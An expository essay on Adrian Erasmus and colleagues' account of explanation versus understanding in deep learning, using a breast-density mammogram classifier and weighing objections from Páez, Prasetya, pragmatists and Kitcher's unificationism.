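# Adrian Erasmus on explanation and interpretability in deep learning

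## Adrian Erasmus and the puzzle about accuracy, explanation and trust

Adrian Erasmus is a philosopher of science and medicine at the University of Alabama. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that even very complex artificial intelligence (AI) systems already have explanations, but that people often lack one they can understand. In their account, interpreting means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

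Most of Erasmus's research concerns medical evidence. He received his doctorate in history and philosophy of science from Cambridge in 2021 and joined the University of Alabama that autumn as an assistant professor. In *Philosophy of Medicine*, a course description published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2025, he gives the same post and says he helps direct an institute for pre-medical students. He has written on bias in clinical research, on the classification of diseases, and on when p-hacking (re-running analyses until one gives a statistically significant result) might be warranted. PhilPeople's *University of Alabama Department of Philosophy*, a publications list, still included him in June 2026, but his last entry there on AI is "Interpretability and Unification", a six-page follow-up with Tyler Brunet from 2022. He still teaches philosophy of AI. Brunet had a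 short career as an evolutionary biologist before he turned to the philosophy of biology, according to *Tyler Brunet*, a University of Exeter staff profile from his time there as a research fellow. Eyal Fisher worked at the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute when the 2020 paper came out.

### From a mammogram to a label

The paper's running example is a system that rates breast density in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of cancer and can hide a tumour on the image. Radiologists sort mammograms into four standard categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous (mostly dense) and dense. Ratings vary between radiologists, sometimes dramatically, according to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, and this was one reason to automate the task.

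The machine in question is a neural network, a layered computing system whose numerical weights come from training on data. An image enters it as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer after that consists of nodes, and every node carries out the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed non-linear function. A node with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore outputs

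f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are its weights and b is its bias. A common choice for f returns zero when the total is negative and leaves a positive total alone. The output then becomes an input to nodes in the next layer. At the far end there is one number per category, say 0.02, 0.11, 0.71 and 0.16, and the system assigns the image to whichever category has the highest. In this case that is the third, heterogeneous.

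In training, a program feeds the network images that radiologists have already rated, measures how far the network's output is from each rating, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the result is a very long list of weights that work, though nobody chose any of them by hand.

*Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), by Lehman, Yala and colleagues, describes the breast-density classifier that Erasmus and his coauthors use. The classifier follows a standard 18-layer design, ResNet-18. The first 17 layers are convolution layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a given pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The last layer connects every incoming number to every output.

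The team, from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, taken between January 2009 and May 2011. They trained the network on 41,479 of these and tested it on 8,677 others (the philosophers' paper gives 8,977). In the test, the network agreed with the original radiologist's rating 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when the only choice was dense or non-dense. The hospital then put the network into routine use, and agreement rose to 90% and 94% over 10,763 consecutive mammograms.

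The clinical figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. According to MIT News, a radiologist opened each scan with the network's rating already on the screen and then accepted or rejected it. The 94% is therefore the share of ratings that radiologists accepted, which they did 10,149 times. Agreement of this kind is easier to achieve than agreement between two parties who rate separately. For a cleaner comparison, five radiologists rated 500 of the test images without seeing the network's answer. Lehman and colleagues reported the results on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Kappa was 0.67 in the main test, 0.78 against the five radiologists' consensus, and 0.85 in the clinic. These results are from 2019 and a single hospital, and all of them compare the network with radiologists' opinions, so "accurate" here means that the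 network rates images much as experts do.

### Why the weights do not satisfy anyone

Every step the classifier takes to reach a label is open to inspection. A technician with enough time could print out every weight, redo the arithmetic on paper and get the same label. This raises the question of what more anyone could want.

In the philosophy of science, the explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans consists of the statements, or depicted parts, that explain it. Suppose the explanandum is that the classifier put a certain mammogram in the heterogeneous category. The explanans can then be the pixel values, the weights, the pattern of connections and the rule of choosing the category with the highest output. Together, these fully determine the label.

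A radiologist who asked why the image got that label would learn very little from the printout of weights. She was probably hoping to hear about solid white patches in some region of the breast, and no weight in the list corresponds to such patches. A network of this design has millions of weights, and each affects the prediction only in combination with many others. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test: a person should be able to take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The breast-density classifier falls far short of that. But a plain decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, also fails the test once it is deep enough, so the problem comes from the size of the calculation and the limits of the person following it, and is not specific to neural networks.

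### The puzzle

In medicine, doctors need explanations to justify decisions to patients, and engineers need them to catch bad rules before those rules hurt someone. A well-known case, which Lipton retells from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model for predicting death from pneumonia. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct on the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that was saving them. Someone had to inspect the model to find this problem, because it scored well on past cases.

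Put that worry together with the complexity of modern networks and a paradox follows. As Erasmus and colleagues present it, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. On hard problems, high accuracy requires a highly complex network.
2. The more complex a network is, the less explainable its outputs are.
3. Nobody can assess whether a system is trustworthy without an explanation of its outputs.
4. So the most accurate systems are the ones whose trustworthiness nobody can assess.

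The first two premises together make up what the authors call the accuracy-explainability trade-off, the common view that the more accurate an AI system is, the less it can be explained. They rightly find the conclusion peculiar, because accuracy ought to count in favour of trusting a system, but in this argument it prevents anyone from judging whether to trust it.

Each premise is open to doubt. The breast-density figures lend the first only modest support, since the network reached a kappa of 0.67 in testing and commercial density programs of the time reached about 0.6 at most. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), rejected the premise as a general rule and called a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "a myth". Someone could accept the second premise, that explainability declines as networks grow, and still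 think that plenty remains. The conclusion follows only if networks like the classifier have fallen below the level of explainability needed to assess trust, which people who call such systems "black boxes" generally believe.

The plausibility of the third premise depends on what trust means, and Lipton pointed out that writers on the subject rarely define it. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust without an explanation. If it is confidence that the model will serve its real purpose, rather than just meet the measurable target it was trained on, then accuracy can be insufficient, as the pneumonia case shows. Lipton also considered trust as willingness to hand over control. In that sense, it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many, since relying on a model that errs only where humans also err adds no errors.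 The puzzle is strongest on the second reading, where the doubt is about purposes that the accuracy score doesn't measure.

Erasmus and colleagues found three responses. Some writers would give up accuracy and build simpler models for medicine. Others treat the trade-off as a technical challenge and look for methods that make complex systems more explainable, which was the aim of a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. A third group denies that there is a special problem, either because human decision makers are just as opaque (doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked) or because, as Rudin holds, a simpler model can sometimes do the task equally well.

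The disagreement continued for years. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote contrasted the search for explanation methods with two rival approaches: models that are interpretable by design, and reliabilism, which bases trust on a system's reliability. In 2025, Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act on their own, but not against unexplainable medical AI in general.

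### Three words for one thing

Erasmus and colleagues object that all of these responses depend on what an explanation is, which the participants had mostly not defined. They argue that writers on machine learning had used "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, sometimes within a single definition. In an influential paper, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues required explanations to be interpretable, which they defined as providing "qualitative understanding" of how inputs relate to the output. Others equated interpretability with explainability.

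Using "explainable" loosely can make a bad argument look like a good one. Complexity obviously makes a network harder to understand, but the claim that it leaves the network without an explanation is different and much stronger. Anyone who uses "explainable" for both can establish the weak claim and then draw conclusions from the strong one. The authors think this happened in much of the debate, and that many calls for explainability were really requests for a more understandable version of explanations that already existed.

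Lipton had made a similar complaint about the vocabulary four years earlier, concluding that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and covered several distinct ideas. He sorted these into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and it might apply to the whole model, its individual parts or the procedure that trained it. Post-hoc explanation covers useful information extracted afterwards, such as a verbal rationale, a map of the pixels that most influenced the output, or a set of similar past cases. A post-hoc explanation does not require transparency. People explain their decisions although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains, and those explanations may not describe how they actually decided. Lipton did not supply a single definition of interpretability himself, but he advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix one first.

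Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), drew a more radical conclusion. She agreed that the words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, but argued that this matters less than others had supposed, because people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or ensuring that it does not discriminate. There may be other ways to achieve those aims. For instance, an auditor can check whether a lending model treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions for each, without interpreting anything. In her view, people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. Erasmus and colleagues find her point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it gives no reason to stop defining the term. That limited reply seems right, because even someone who wants interpretability only as a means has to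 know what it is to tell whether it would help.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) took the position furthest from theirs. Like them, he wanted to keep explanation and understanding apart, and he complained that the word "explanation" loses any definite meaning if it covers anything that makes a model clearer. But he thought neural networks could not be explained in the older philosophical sense. An explanation in that sense has to be true, a requirement known as factivity, and giving a true one requires access to the causes of the thing explained. Páez held that opaque networks prevent this access. Their training involves randomness, and in his view nobody can trace a particular success or failure to particular causal paths through the layers, even with all the weights and the whole training set.

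Páez recommended giving up the search for explanations and aiming directly at understanding, which people can gain even from something partly false. A subway map, for example, helps passengers understand the subway better by distorting distances and the position of tunnels. Páez suggested that people can similarly understand a neural network through a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate its outputs, as long as they know where the imitation fails. Erasmus and colleagues agree that people lack understanding, but they hold that explanation was always possible, since in their view making an explanation more complex does not make the thing it explains less explainable.

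## Why complexity does not make a network unexplainable

Whether a complex network has an explanation depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have debated since the late 1940s. Erasmus and colleagues take the four most discussed accounts, called models of explanation, and ask of each whether an explanation that meets its conditions would still meet them if someone made the explanation more complicated.

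They answer yes in all four cases and call the result the indefeasibility thesis. It holds that adding complexity to an explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. In 2020 they worded this a little more cautiously, writing that added complexity "does not entail" a loss of explainability. The thesis concerns whether something is an explanation at all, not whether it is a good one. As Erasmus and Brunet (2022) put it in *Interpretability and Unification*, "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations." A more complicated explanation may be less appealing, harder to follow or simply bad.

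### Deduction from laws

The oldest of the four is the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948 ("nomological" means concerning laws). On this model, to explain something is to deduce it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law of nature, or a statement that works like one, and the deduction must fail without it. Erasmus and his coauthors give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. Its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and the particular fact that someone has brought a magnet close.

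Now let L be the laws, E the particular facts and x the thing to be explained. Replace L with a longer list of more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which together entail L. Then:

if L + E entails x, and {L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ} entails L, then {L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ} + E entails x.

Whatever follows from L also follows from any list of laws that entails L, however long the list is. In the bearing example, the longer list might contain the laws of motion and the law that determines the magnetic force on a given volume of steel. Most people would like this explanation less, but it is still a deduction from laws.

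The authors extend the argument to the facts. Someone might describe these in finer detail by adding the magnet's starting distance or the friction of the table. If the finer description entails the old one, x still follows. If it corrects the old one or uses quite different terms, x is not guaranteed to follow, and the authors simply assume that suitable laws are available.

Some changes to an explanation do more than add complexity. A well-known puzzle for this model concerns salt that someone has cast a spell on. The premise "all hexed salt dissolves in water" implies that this hexed salt will dissolve, although the spell has nothing to do with it. Erasmus and colleagues accept that such irrelevant premises make an explanation much worse without destroying it. The premise that *only* hexed salt dissolves would destroy it, because that premise is false. They add that the complexity of an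 accurate network is not irrelevant in the way the spell is, which seems right for weights that the calculation uses.

To explain a single label from the breast-density classifier in this way, the authors treat the network's weights and the rule for choosing a category as the law-like part, and the pixel values as particular facts. They also list the output value as a premise, which is unnecessary because the weights and pixels already determine it.

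Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss the same kind of explanation, a full record of the network's calculation on one input. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the causal workings inside neural networks.) They point out that the record amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. The output therefore follows deductively from the record, but whether weights can serve as laws is a harder question.

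### When new facts lower the probability

Hempel added the inductive-statistical model for events that no law makes certain. In this model, a statistical law and particular facts explain an event by making it probable. The authors give the example of a patient with breast cancer who carries a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of the disease. For the classifier, they use the model to explain the network's accuracy rather than any single label. The training procedure supplies the statistical laws, the mammograms supply the facts, and together they make it probable that the network's ratings are accurate.

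Complexity has a different effect here because a new fact can change the probability. If laws S and facts E support x with probability p, the authors write the support after adding further laws or facts C as p ± c. The reasoning is still inductive after the addition, so in their view x remains explainable.

Suppose the classifier agrees with radiologists on 90% of mammograms, and it agrees with a radiologist on a particular image. The statistical explanation gives that agreement a support of 0.9. We then learn that the image came from an old scanner, and that the network agrees with radiologists on only 30% of that scanner's images (an invented figure). The support falls to 0.3, even though the network did agree. This raises the question of whether anything still explains the agreement.

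In describing the model, Erasmus and his coauthors write that if the probability of cancer given the mutation were lower, the mutation could not explain the patient's cancer, even if the patient had it. A few pages later they write that an outcome with a low probability has a less "successful" or "good" explanation but is no less explainable. These statements conflict, because a low probability cannot both rule out an explanation and merely make it worse.

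Going back to the probability of 0.9 does not help, because Hempel required a statistical explanation to take account of all the relevant information, which now includes the scanner. The remaining argument gives disagreement a probability of 0.7, but the actual outcome was agreement. If its premises explain agreement, they would have explained disagreement even better.

The authors' notation also allows the probability itself to be explained. The new premises do support the conclusion that the probability of agreement is 0.3, but that is a different fact from this morning's agreement. The cautious wording of 2020 does not help either. It may be true that added complexity does not always destroy a statistical explanation, but if it sometimes does, nobody can infer from the thesis alone that a particular network still has one.

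The thesis fails for Hempel's original inductive-statistical model. The authors could fix this by dropping the model's requirement of a high probability, though neither of their papers does so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, two later models, statistical relevance and probabilistic causality, don't have that requirement. Peter Railton argued in 1978 that to explain a chance event is to describe the chance mechanism behind it, whether or not anyone could have expected the event. However, his version needs real physical chances, and a trained classifier's arithmetic contains none. Statistical relevance would suit the scanner case better, because it requires only the factors that change the odds. The damage to the thesis is limited in any case, since each label still has its deductive explanation.

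### Causes and mechanisms

In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model (1984), explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of causal processes and causal interactions. A process, such as a sound wave, carries its own structure, or a mark left on it, continuously through space and time. An interaction happens when processes meet and change each other, as in noise cancellation, where one sound wave interferes with another of inverted phase.

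The new mechanist model, which Machamer, Darden and Craver set out in 2000, requires an explanation to describe, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon from starting to finishing conditions. Textbook diagrams of protein synthesis are typical examples, in which the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA and the activities include binding between them.

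Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity rules out neither causal nor mechanistic explanation. Someone who discovers further processes or entities can give a more detailed account of how the phenomenon came about, and that account is still causal. Similarly, "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less." They consider the worry that some systems are too tangled to break down into parts, and reply that a description of a network's parts is already available. This is true of nodes and layers but less clearly true of their functions, since a technician can know exactly what a node calculates without knowing what it contributes to recognising dense tissue.

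In the causal-mechanical explanation of the classifier, the processes are the image entering the network and each convolution layer performing its operations, and the interactions are the signals between nodes and layers. The new mechanist explanation could describe images going in and labels coming out, or the nodes and layers, or the electronic circuits underneath. The authors prefer nodes and layers as the entities, with signalling, input and output as the activities. The image and the network's configuration are the starting conditions, and the classification ends the process. They see no reason to describe the circuits unless somebody shows that a classification depends on what happens in them. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how some AI researchers already work in a similar way, using strategies from the life sciences to divide trained systems into functional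 parts and manipulate these experimentally.

Erasmus and his coauthors could have defended their thesis more easily by adopting what philosophers call the ontic view, on which the mechanism itself is the explanation, rather than anyone's description of it. Every existing network would then have an explanation, however complex it was. Erasmus and his coauthors reject this approach because it would make the thesis irrelevant. People who call for explainable AI want an account that someone can give them, and pointing to the machine does not provide one. The thesis therefore treats an explanation as what the philosopher Carl Craver called an "explanatory text", which has to describe the world accurately. This makes the thesis more interesting but also easier to challenge, since someone may doubt that anyone can write the text.

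### Trivial or false?

Páez raises this doubt in *Axe the X in XAI*, a March 2024 preprint later published as a chapter in Durán and Pozzi's collection *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026). He argues that the claim that opaque systems have scientific explanations is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever set of causes or states produced a prediction, known or unknown, then every prediction has one and the claim is trivial. If an explanation is a true description of what produced the prediction, the claim is false, in his view, because people cannot always give one. Erasmus and his coauthors themselves rejected the first, ontic view of explanation, so the dispute is about whether a true description is available.

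Páez's best argument relies on Hempel's requirement that a law be general, which rules out any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. A list of weights looks like such a statement: one connection has the value 0.037, another has −0.52, and so on for millions more. Páez thinks this is enough to refute the deductive explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They judge the record of a network's calculation to be a valid causal explanation, but one that provides no general laws or principles.

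The objection succeeds against the explanation as the authors wrote it, with the weights among the laws. One possible repair, which they have not published, is to count the weights among the particular facts in Hempel's model, along with the pixel values. The law would then be a generalisation about all networks of this design: for any weights and any image, a computer that runs the program correctly gives the result of a specified calculation. That statement mentions no individual network, and it covers images that nobody has tried. A strict follower of Hempel might still call it a mixture of mathematics and engineering rather than a law of nature, but the authors only ask for something law-like.

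Páez also weakens his own case. Earlier in the chapter, he says that a trained model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, which makes it more like a law of nature than a single fact. He concludes that the four models, which explain particular events, cannot explain a network as a whole. That is a fair limit on what the authors have established. He is also inconsistent about determinism, which the deduction requires. He first doubts that the same inputs guarantee the same prediction, but later grants that a trained model does not behave at random.

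His argument about access is much weaker. He claims that nobody can verify the values of the weights, because the hidden layers can't be accessed directly, and that humans can therefore never know the true description of the model. But "hidden" only means that the layers are between the input and the output. Anyone who has the trained classifier can print its weights and what each hidden node computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers know a network's weights and architecture from the start and can intervene at any point as precisely as they like.

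Páez's description does fit an outsider, such as a patient, or a hospital that uses a commercial system whose maker keeps the weights secret. This is a real obstacle, and it counts against the authors' remark that "we do have access" to explanations, if "we" includes everyone. But the obstacle is secrecy, which would make even a formula with three terms just as inaccessible, so the argument does not bear on a thesis about complexity.

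Páez also points out that even someone who can see all the weights will struggle to relate them to features of the image, but Erasmus and his coauthors would call that a lack of understanding.

The remaining argument about the weights concerns identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough data would rule out every setting of its parameters except one, and neural networks generally aren't identifiable. For example, swapping two nodes in the same layer of a simple network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Páez infers that nobody can tell which of many equivalent models produced a given prediction. That would follow for someone who had to work out the weights from the data, but training ends with one particular list of weights, and whoever has that list can read it.

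A related problem remains even for people who can read every weight: more than one explanation can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of a certain kind. They found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations for any one of them. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found perfect implementations of both inside the same network.

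This result does not affect an explanation that only lists the weights and the calculation. But Erasmus and his coauthors also mention "higher level" mechanistic explanations, in which particular layers or nodes have more intuitive roles. Those explanations have to be true as well, and the usual tests may not show which of several incompatible candidates is true.

Páez deals with the other three models more quickly. He objects that people would learn from a statistical explanation only that a reliable network is reliable, and that it is unclear how details of a training procedure could become statistical laws. The second objection stands, because the authors give no example of such a law.

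Páez rejects the causal models because he thinks a neural network is a mathematical structure. The signals between its nodes are numbers, so in his view talk of causes is only an analogy. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, a chapter in the same collection, also interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. Páez's objection works against the causal-mechanical explanation as the authors give it, because Salmon's processes travel through space and time, and a convolution described as arithmetic does not. Páez accepts that the electronic events in the computer are causal, but says that nobody could match them to the mathematical steps, and that each run uses different physical components. This goes too far, because engineers have already settled which physical states stand for which numbers in order to make computers work, and someone can describe one run even if the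 next would use other parts of the chip.

The new mechanist explanation fares better. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats neural networks as systems with causal mechanisms and draws on interventionism, which identifies causes by what would change if someone manipulated part of a system. Nodes pass this test, since a technician can set one node's output to zero, run the same mammogram again and see whether the label changes. Páez wonders why Erasmus and his coauthors did not adopt an account of this kind. They say it is because James Woodward's version also requires explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider a matter of quality. They could accept his test for causes without that requirement, though they have not said so in print.

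Even if these replies work, the explanation they defend may be too easily obtained to matter. Any computer program has a record of its calculation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call this explanation "trivial", since it is always available and usually not illuminating. Erasmus and colleagues anticipated the objection that the thesis forces us to accept many bad explanations. They reply that this is partly just how science works, since it often begins with unsatisfying explanations and then produces better ones from them.

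## Explanation without understanding, and the dispute over unification

An explanation often seems unsatisfying because the person who receives it doesn't understand it, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it may still be a genuine explanation. They rely on two claims they find in most recent philosophical work on understanding. The first is that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. The second is that understanding also requires something more, which does not depend on the qualities of the explanation alone.

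Philosophers disagree about what this extra condition is. Henk de Regt holds that the explanation must rest on a theory the scientist finds intelligible, meaning she can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. Michael Strevens says a person must grasp a correct explanation, and he treats grasping as a psychological state. Kareem Khalifa also requires grasping but describes it as a cognitive state resembling scientific knowledge. On all three views, two people can have the same explanation while only one understands.

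The first claim implies that people do not understand what they cannot explain, but it leaves open whether they can explain what they do not understand. Erasmus and his coauthors think people give explanations without understanding all the time, as part of learning. A technician who explains a label by deriving it from the classifier's weights may still not know what in the mammogram mattered.

An explanation can therefore be too complex to understand and still be an explanation. Erasmus and his co-authors conclude that the accuracy-explainability trade-off is actually a trade-off between accuracy and understandability. This trade-off varies from person to person, since the engineer who built a network may follow an explanation that is useless to a radiologist.

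Both claims are open to dispute. Páez rejects the first because he thinks people can understand a network through a surrogate model without having a true explanation of it. But the separation of explanation from understanding depends mainly on the second claim, which is enough to show that an explanation can exist without understanding.

### Must an explanation suit its audience?

Pragmatists about explanation would not accept even that much, because they think an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. For them, a printout of weights explains nothing to a radiologist who can't make sense of it. Bas van Fraassen, who developed one of the best-known pragmatist theories in 1980, treated explanations as answers to questions, and held that what the asker wants to know depends on the context. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why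 this one is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it was straight before.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and Salmon also accepted that an explanation may enlighten one audience and baffle another. They disagreed with the pragmatists about whether there is a core notion of explanation that can be defined without reference to audiences.

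Erasmus and colleagues give three replies. The first is that their view already allows for context, because people can choose whichever of the four models suits their aims. The second is that pragmatists accept the basic structure of explanans and explanandum and merely add to it, so they could adapt the account of interpretation built on that structure. The third, which Erasmus and colleagues consider the most important, is that separating explanation from understanding shows that complexity hinders understanding, not explanation.

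The first reply doesn't much help a radiologist who can't follow any of the four explanations. The second shows that pragmatists could use the paper's account of interpretation, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about explanation. The third is the best, but it defends the distinction as useful, and a pragmatist could identify the same problem by saying that the printout explains the label to an engineer but not to a radiologist.

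Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a system's explainability to an audience as the extent to which someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that matter for a given purpose. On this definition, complexity makes a system less explainable, as do secrecy, unfamiliar technical language, features that match no human concept, and gaps in knowledge of the field.

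Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. The model is a linear function of only nine features, some clinical and some from brain scans. They judge it highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to build on the research. They find it less explainable to a physician deciding whether to use it at a hospital with a different patient population, because too little is known about what produces the relevant brain activity. Even a very simple model can therefore be less than fully explainable for some purposes.

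In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise the framework and describe explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. They apply the revised framework to methods that score the importance of input features, to interface design and to classroom teaching about AI. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness to the model.

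Much of this disagreement is about words. Nyrup and Robinson's term "explainable to an audience" is close to what Erasmus and his coauthors call understandable, and the 2026 claim concerns the quality of explanations, which the indefeasibility thesis does not address. But the two sides do disagree about truth. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory would let the positions of the stars explain the time of a person's death. Nyrup and Robinson accept a version of this result. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining the prediction is to help relatives who believe in astrology tell a coherent story. On their account, astrological information would count as a good explanation in that context.

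They add that accuracy is nearly always one of an explanation's purposes in medicine, and that a story meant only to comfort may be paternalistic or manipulative. Erasmus and his coauthors hold that the astrological story is never an explanation, because it doesn't describe the world accurately. This view has a practical advantage in medicine, because a patient who receives an explanation doesn't also have to ask whether it was meant to be true.

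### Kitcher's unificationism

Prasetya raises a different objection in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022). He agrees with Erasmus and his coauthors that debates about AI should draw on philosophical accounts of explanation, and he grants that complexity is harmless on the four models they chose. But he points out that they omitted a fifth, unificationism, on which he thinks complexity does matter.

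Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, proposed the account to overcome difficulties with explanation by deduction from laws, and he developed it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). His idea is that science explains by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, which it uses again and again. A pattern is an argument with some of its terms replaced by dummy letters, together with instructions for filling in the letters and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from them. Newtonian mechanics supplies a simple example:

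1. A body of mass M attracts a body of mass m at distance r with the force F = GMm/r².
2. A body of mass m under a force F accelerates at a = F/m.
3. So the second body accelerates towards the first at a = GM/r².

G is a constant of nature, and the instructions are to replace M and m with masses and r with the distance between the bodies' centres. With the Earth's mass and radius, the pattern gives the acceleration of a falling apple, about 9.8 metres per second squared. With the Earth's mass and the distance to the Moon, it gives the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth, about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The same argument pattern therefore covers two phenomena that look quite different.

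Kitcher judges how well a set of patterns unifies by how many conclusions it yields, how few patterns it contains, and how stringent those patterns are, meaning how strictly they limit what may fill their gaps. Without stringency, unification would be too easy, because a pattern such as "P; if P then Q; therefore Q" fits arguments on any subject.

### Does the classifier fail the test?

Prasetya judges the breast-density classifier by the three criteria. It does well on stringency, because only numbers representing pixels may fill the gaps for the input. It fails on range, because all its conclusions are about images of breast tissue. It also fails on economy, because it has a huge number of weights and Prasetya treats them as premises, following the deductive explanation that Erasmus and his coauthors gave. He considers joining the weights into one premise but dismisses this as gerrymandering.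 He concludes that the classifier has no unifying explanation unless a smaller set of principles turns out to yield the weights, and he thinks the same holds for AI systems in general.

Prasetya also questions the line between explanation and understanding. According to unificationists, people gain an objective kind of understanding when they organise their beliefs efficiently. On this view, a theory explains less when it uses more principles than it needs, not when its mathematics is harder to follow, as Schrödinger's equation is compared with Newton's law of gravitation. If Prasetya is right, some complexity damages both understanding and explanation, whoever the audience is.

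His argument about economy is weaker than it looks, because he counts premises, whereas Kitcher counts patterns. Michael Friedman's earlier approach, which Kitcher amended, included minimising premises. Kitcher wanted to reduce "the number of types of facts" that science has to accept without explanation. A Newtonian derivation of how a million stars move needs a million masses and positions, yet nobody considers this a flaw in Newton's theory, since the numbers all fill gaps in the same pattern.

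The weights could fill gaps in the same way. The generalisation about all networks of this design could serve as the pattern, just as it could repair the deductive explanation. It also covers networks that sort photographs of dogs, so the pattern would apply more widely. Prasetya would still have a point, because the Earth's mass also helps to explain tides and satellites, while a weight in the classifier helps to explain only what that classifier does. The explanation of the classifier unifies less than Newton's explanation of the solar system, but it may still count as a unifying explanation.

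### The reply, and what Kitcher wrote

Erasmus and Brunet concede that leaving out unificationism was a gap in the original paper. They also grant that adding a long description of one network to a scientific theory can make the theory less unified, but they deny that this stops an explanation from being one. A derivation that drops out of the set that best unifies our beliefs may still belong to another set that unifies them less well. In their view, it is still an explanation, but it advances understanding less.

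Kitcher's 1989 essay counts against Erasmus and Brunet. He calls the best-unifying set of derivations the explanatory store, and writes that a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store" to count as an acceptable ideal explanation. Erasmus and Brunet say that a derivation is "acceptable" if it belongs to a set that unifies current beliefs. However, Kitcher's definition of "acceptable" requires only that each step be valid and each premise be among those beliefs. Sets of derivations must meet this condition to compete to become the explanatory store, but meeting it doesn't make their derivations explanations.

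The strict rule matters because of cases like the flagpole. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kitcher's solution, science already derives the dimensions of objects from how they came about and what has happened to them since. Deriving dimensions from shadows as well would add a pattern without yielding new conclusions, so the explanatory store excludes that pattern. If derivations from less unified sets also explained, the shadow would explain the height, and Kitcher's account would lose one of its main attractions.

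Erasmus and Brunet also quote Kitcher's remark that "in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive", and add that Prasetya accepts their thesis for deductive explanations. But even if Kitcher is right, some deductions are not explanations, as the flagpole example shows.

Kitcher lets people explain with Newtonian mechanics although they no longer believe it is strictly true, and he allows for new patterns that would enter the explanatory store once scientists accepted them. Neither allowance admits a derivation just because it belongs to a second-best set.

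Jones (1997), in *Unification, reduction, and non-ideal explanations*, offers a more promising way out. He noticed that Kitcher's theory seems to count only the most reductive accounts as explanations, which is not how scientists use the word. He suggested that the theory picks out ideal explanations, and that versions or portions of these can sometimes be explanatory too. In the classifier's case, the physics of the computer's chips might in principle yield every label, which would make the pattern about weights and layers redundant. On Jones's view, the derivation from weights might still explain a label, as a version of the longer physical derivation. His view would not make the shadow explain the flagpole's height, because the shadow played no part in how the flagpole came to be that tall.

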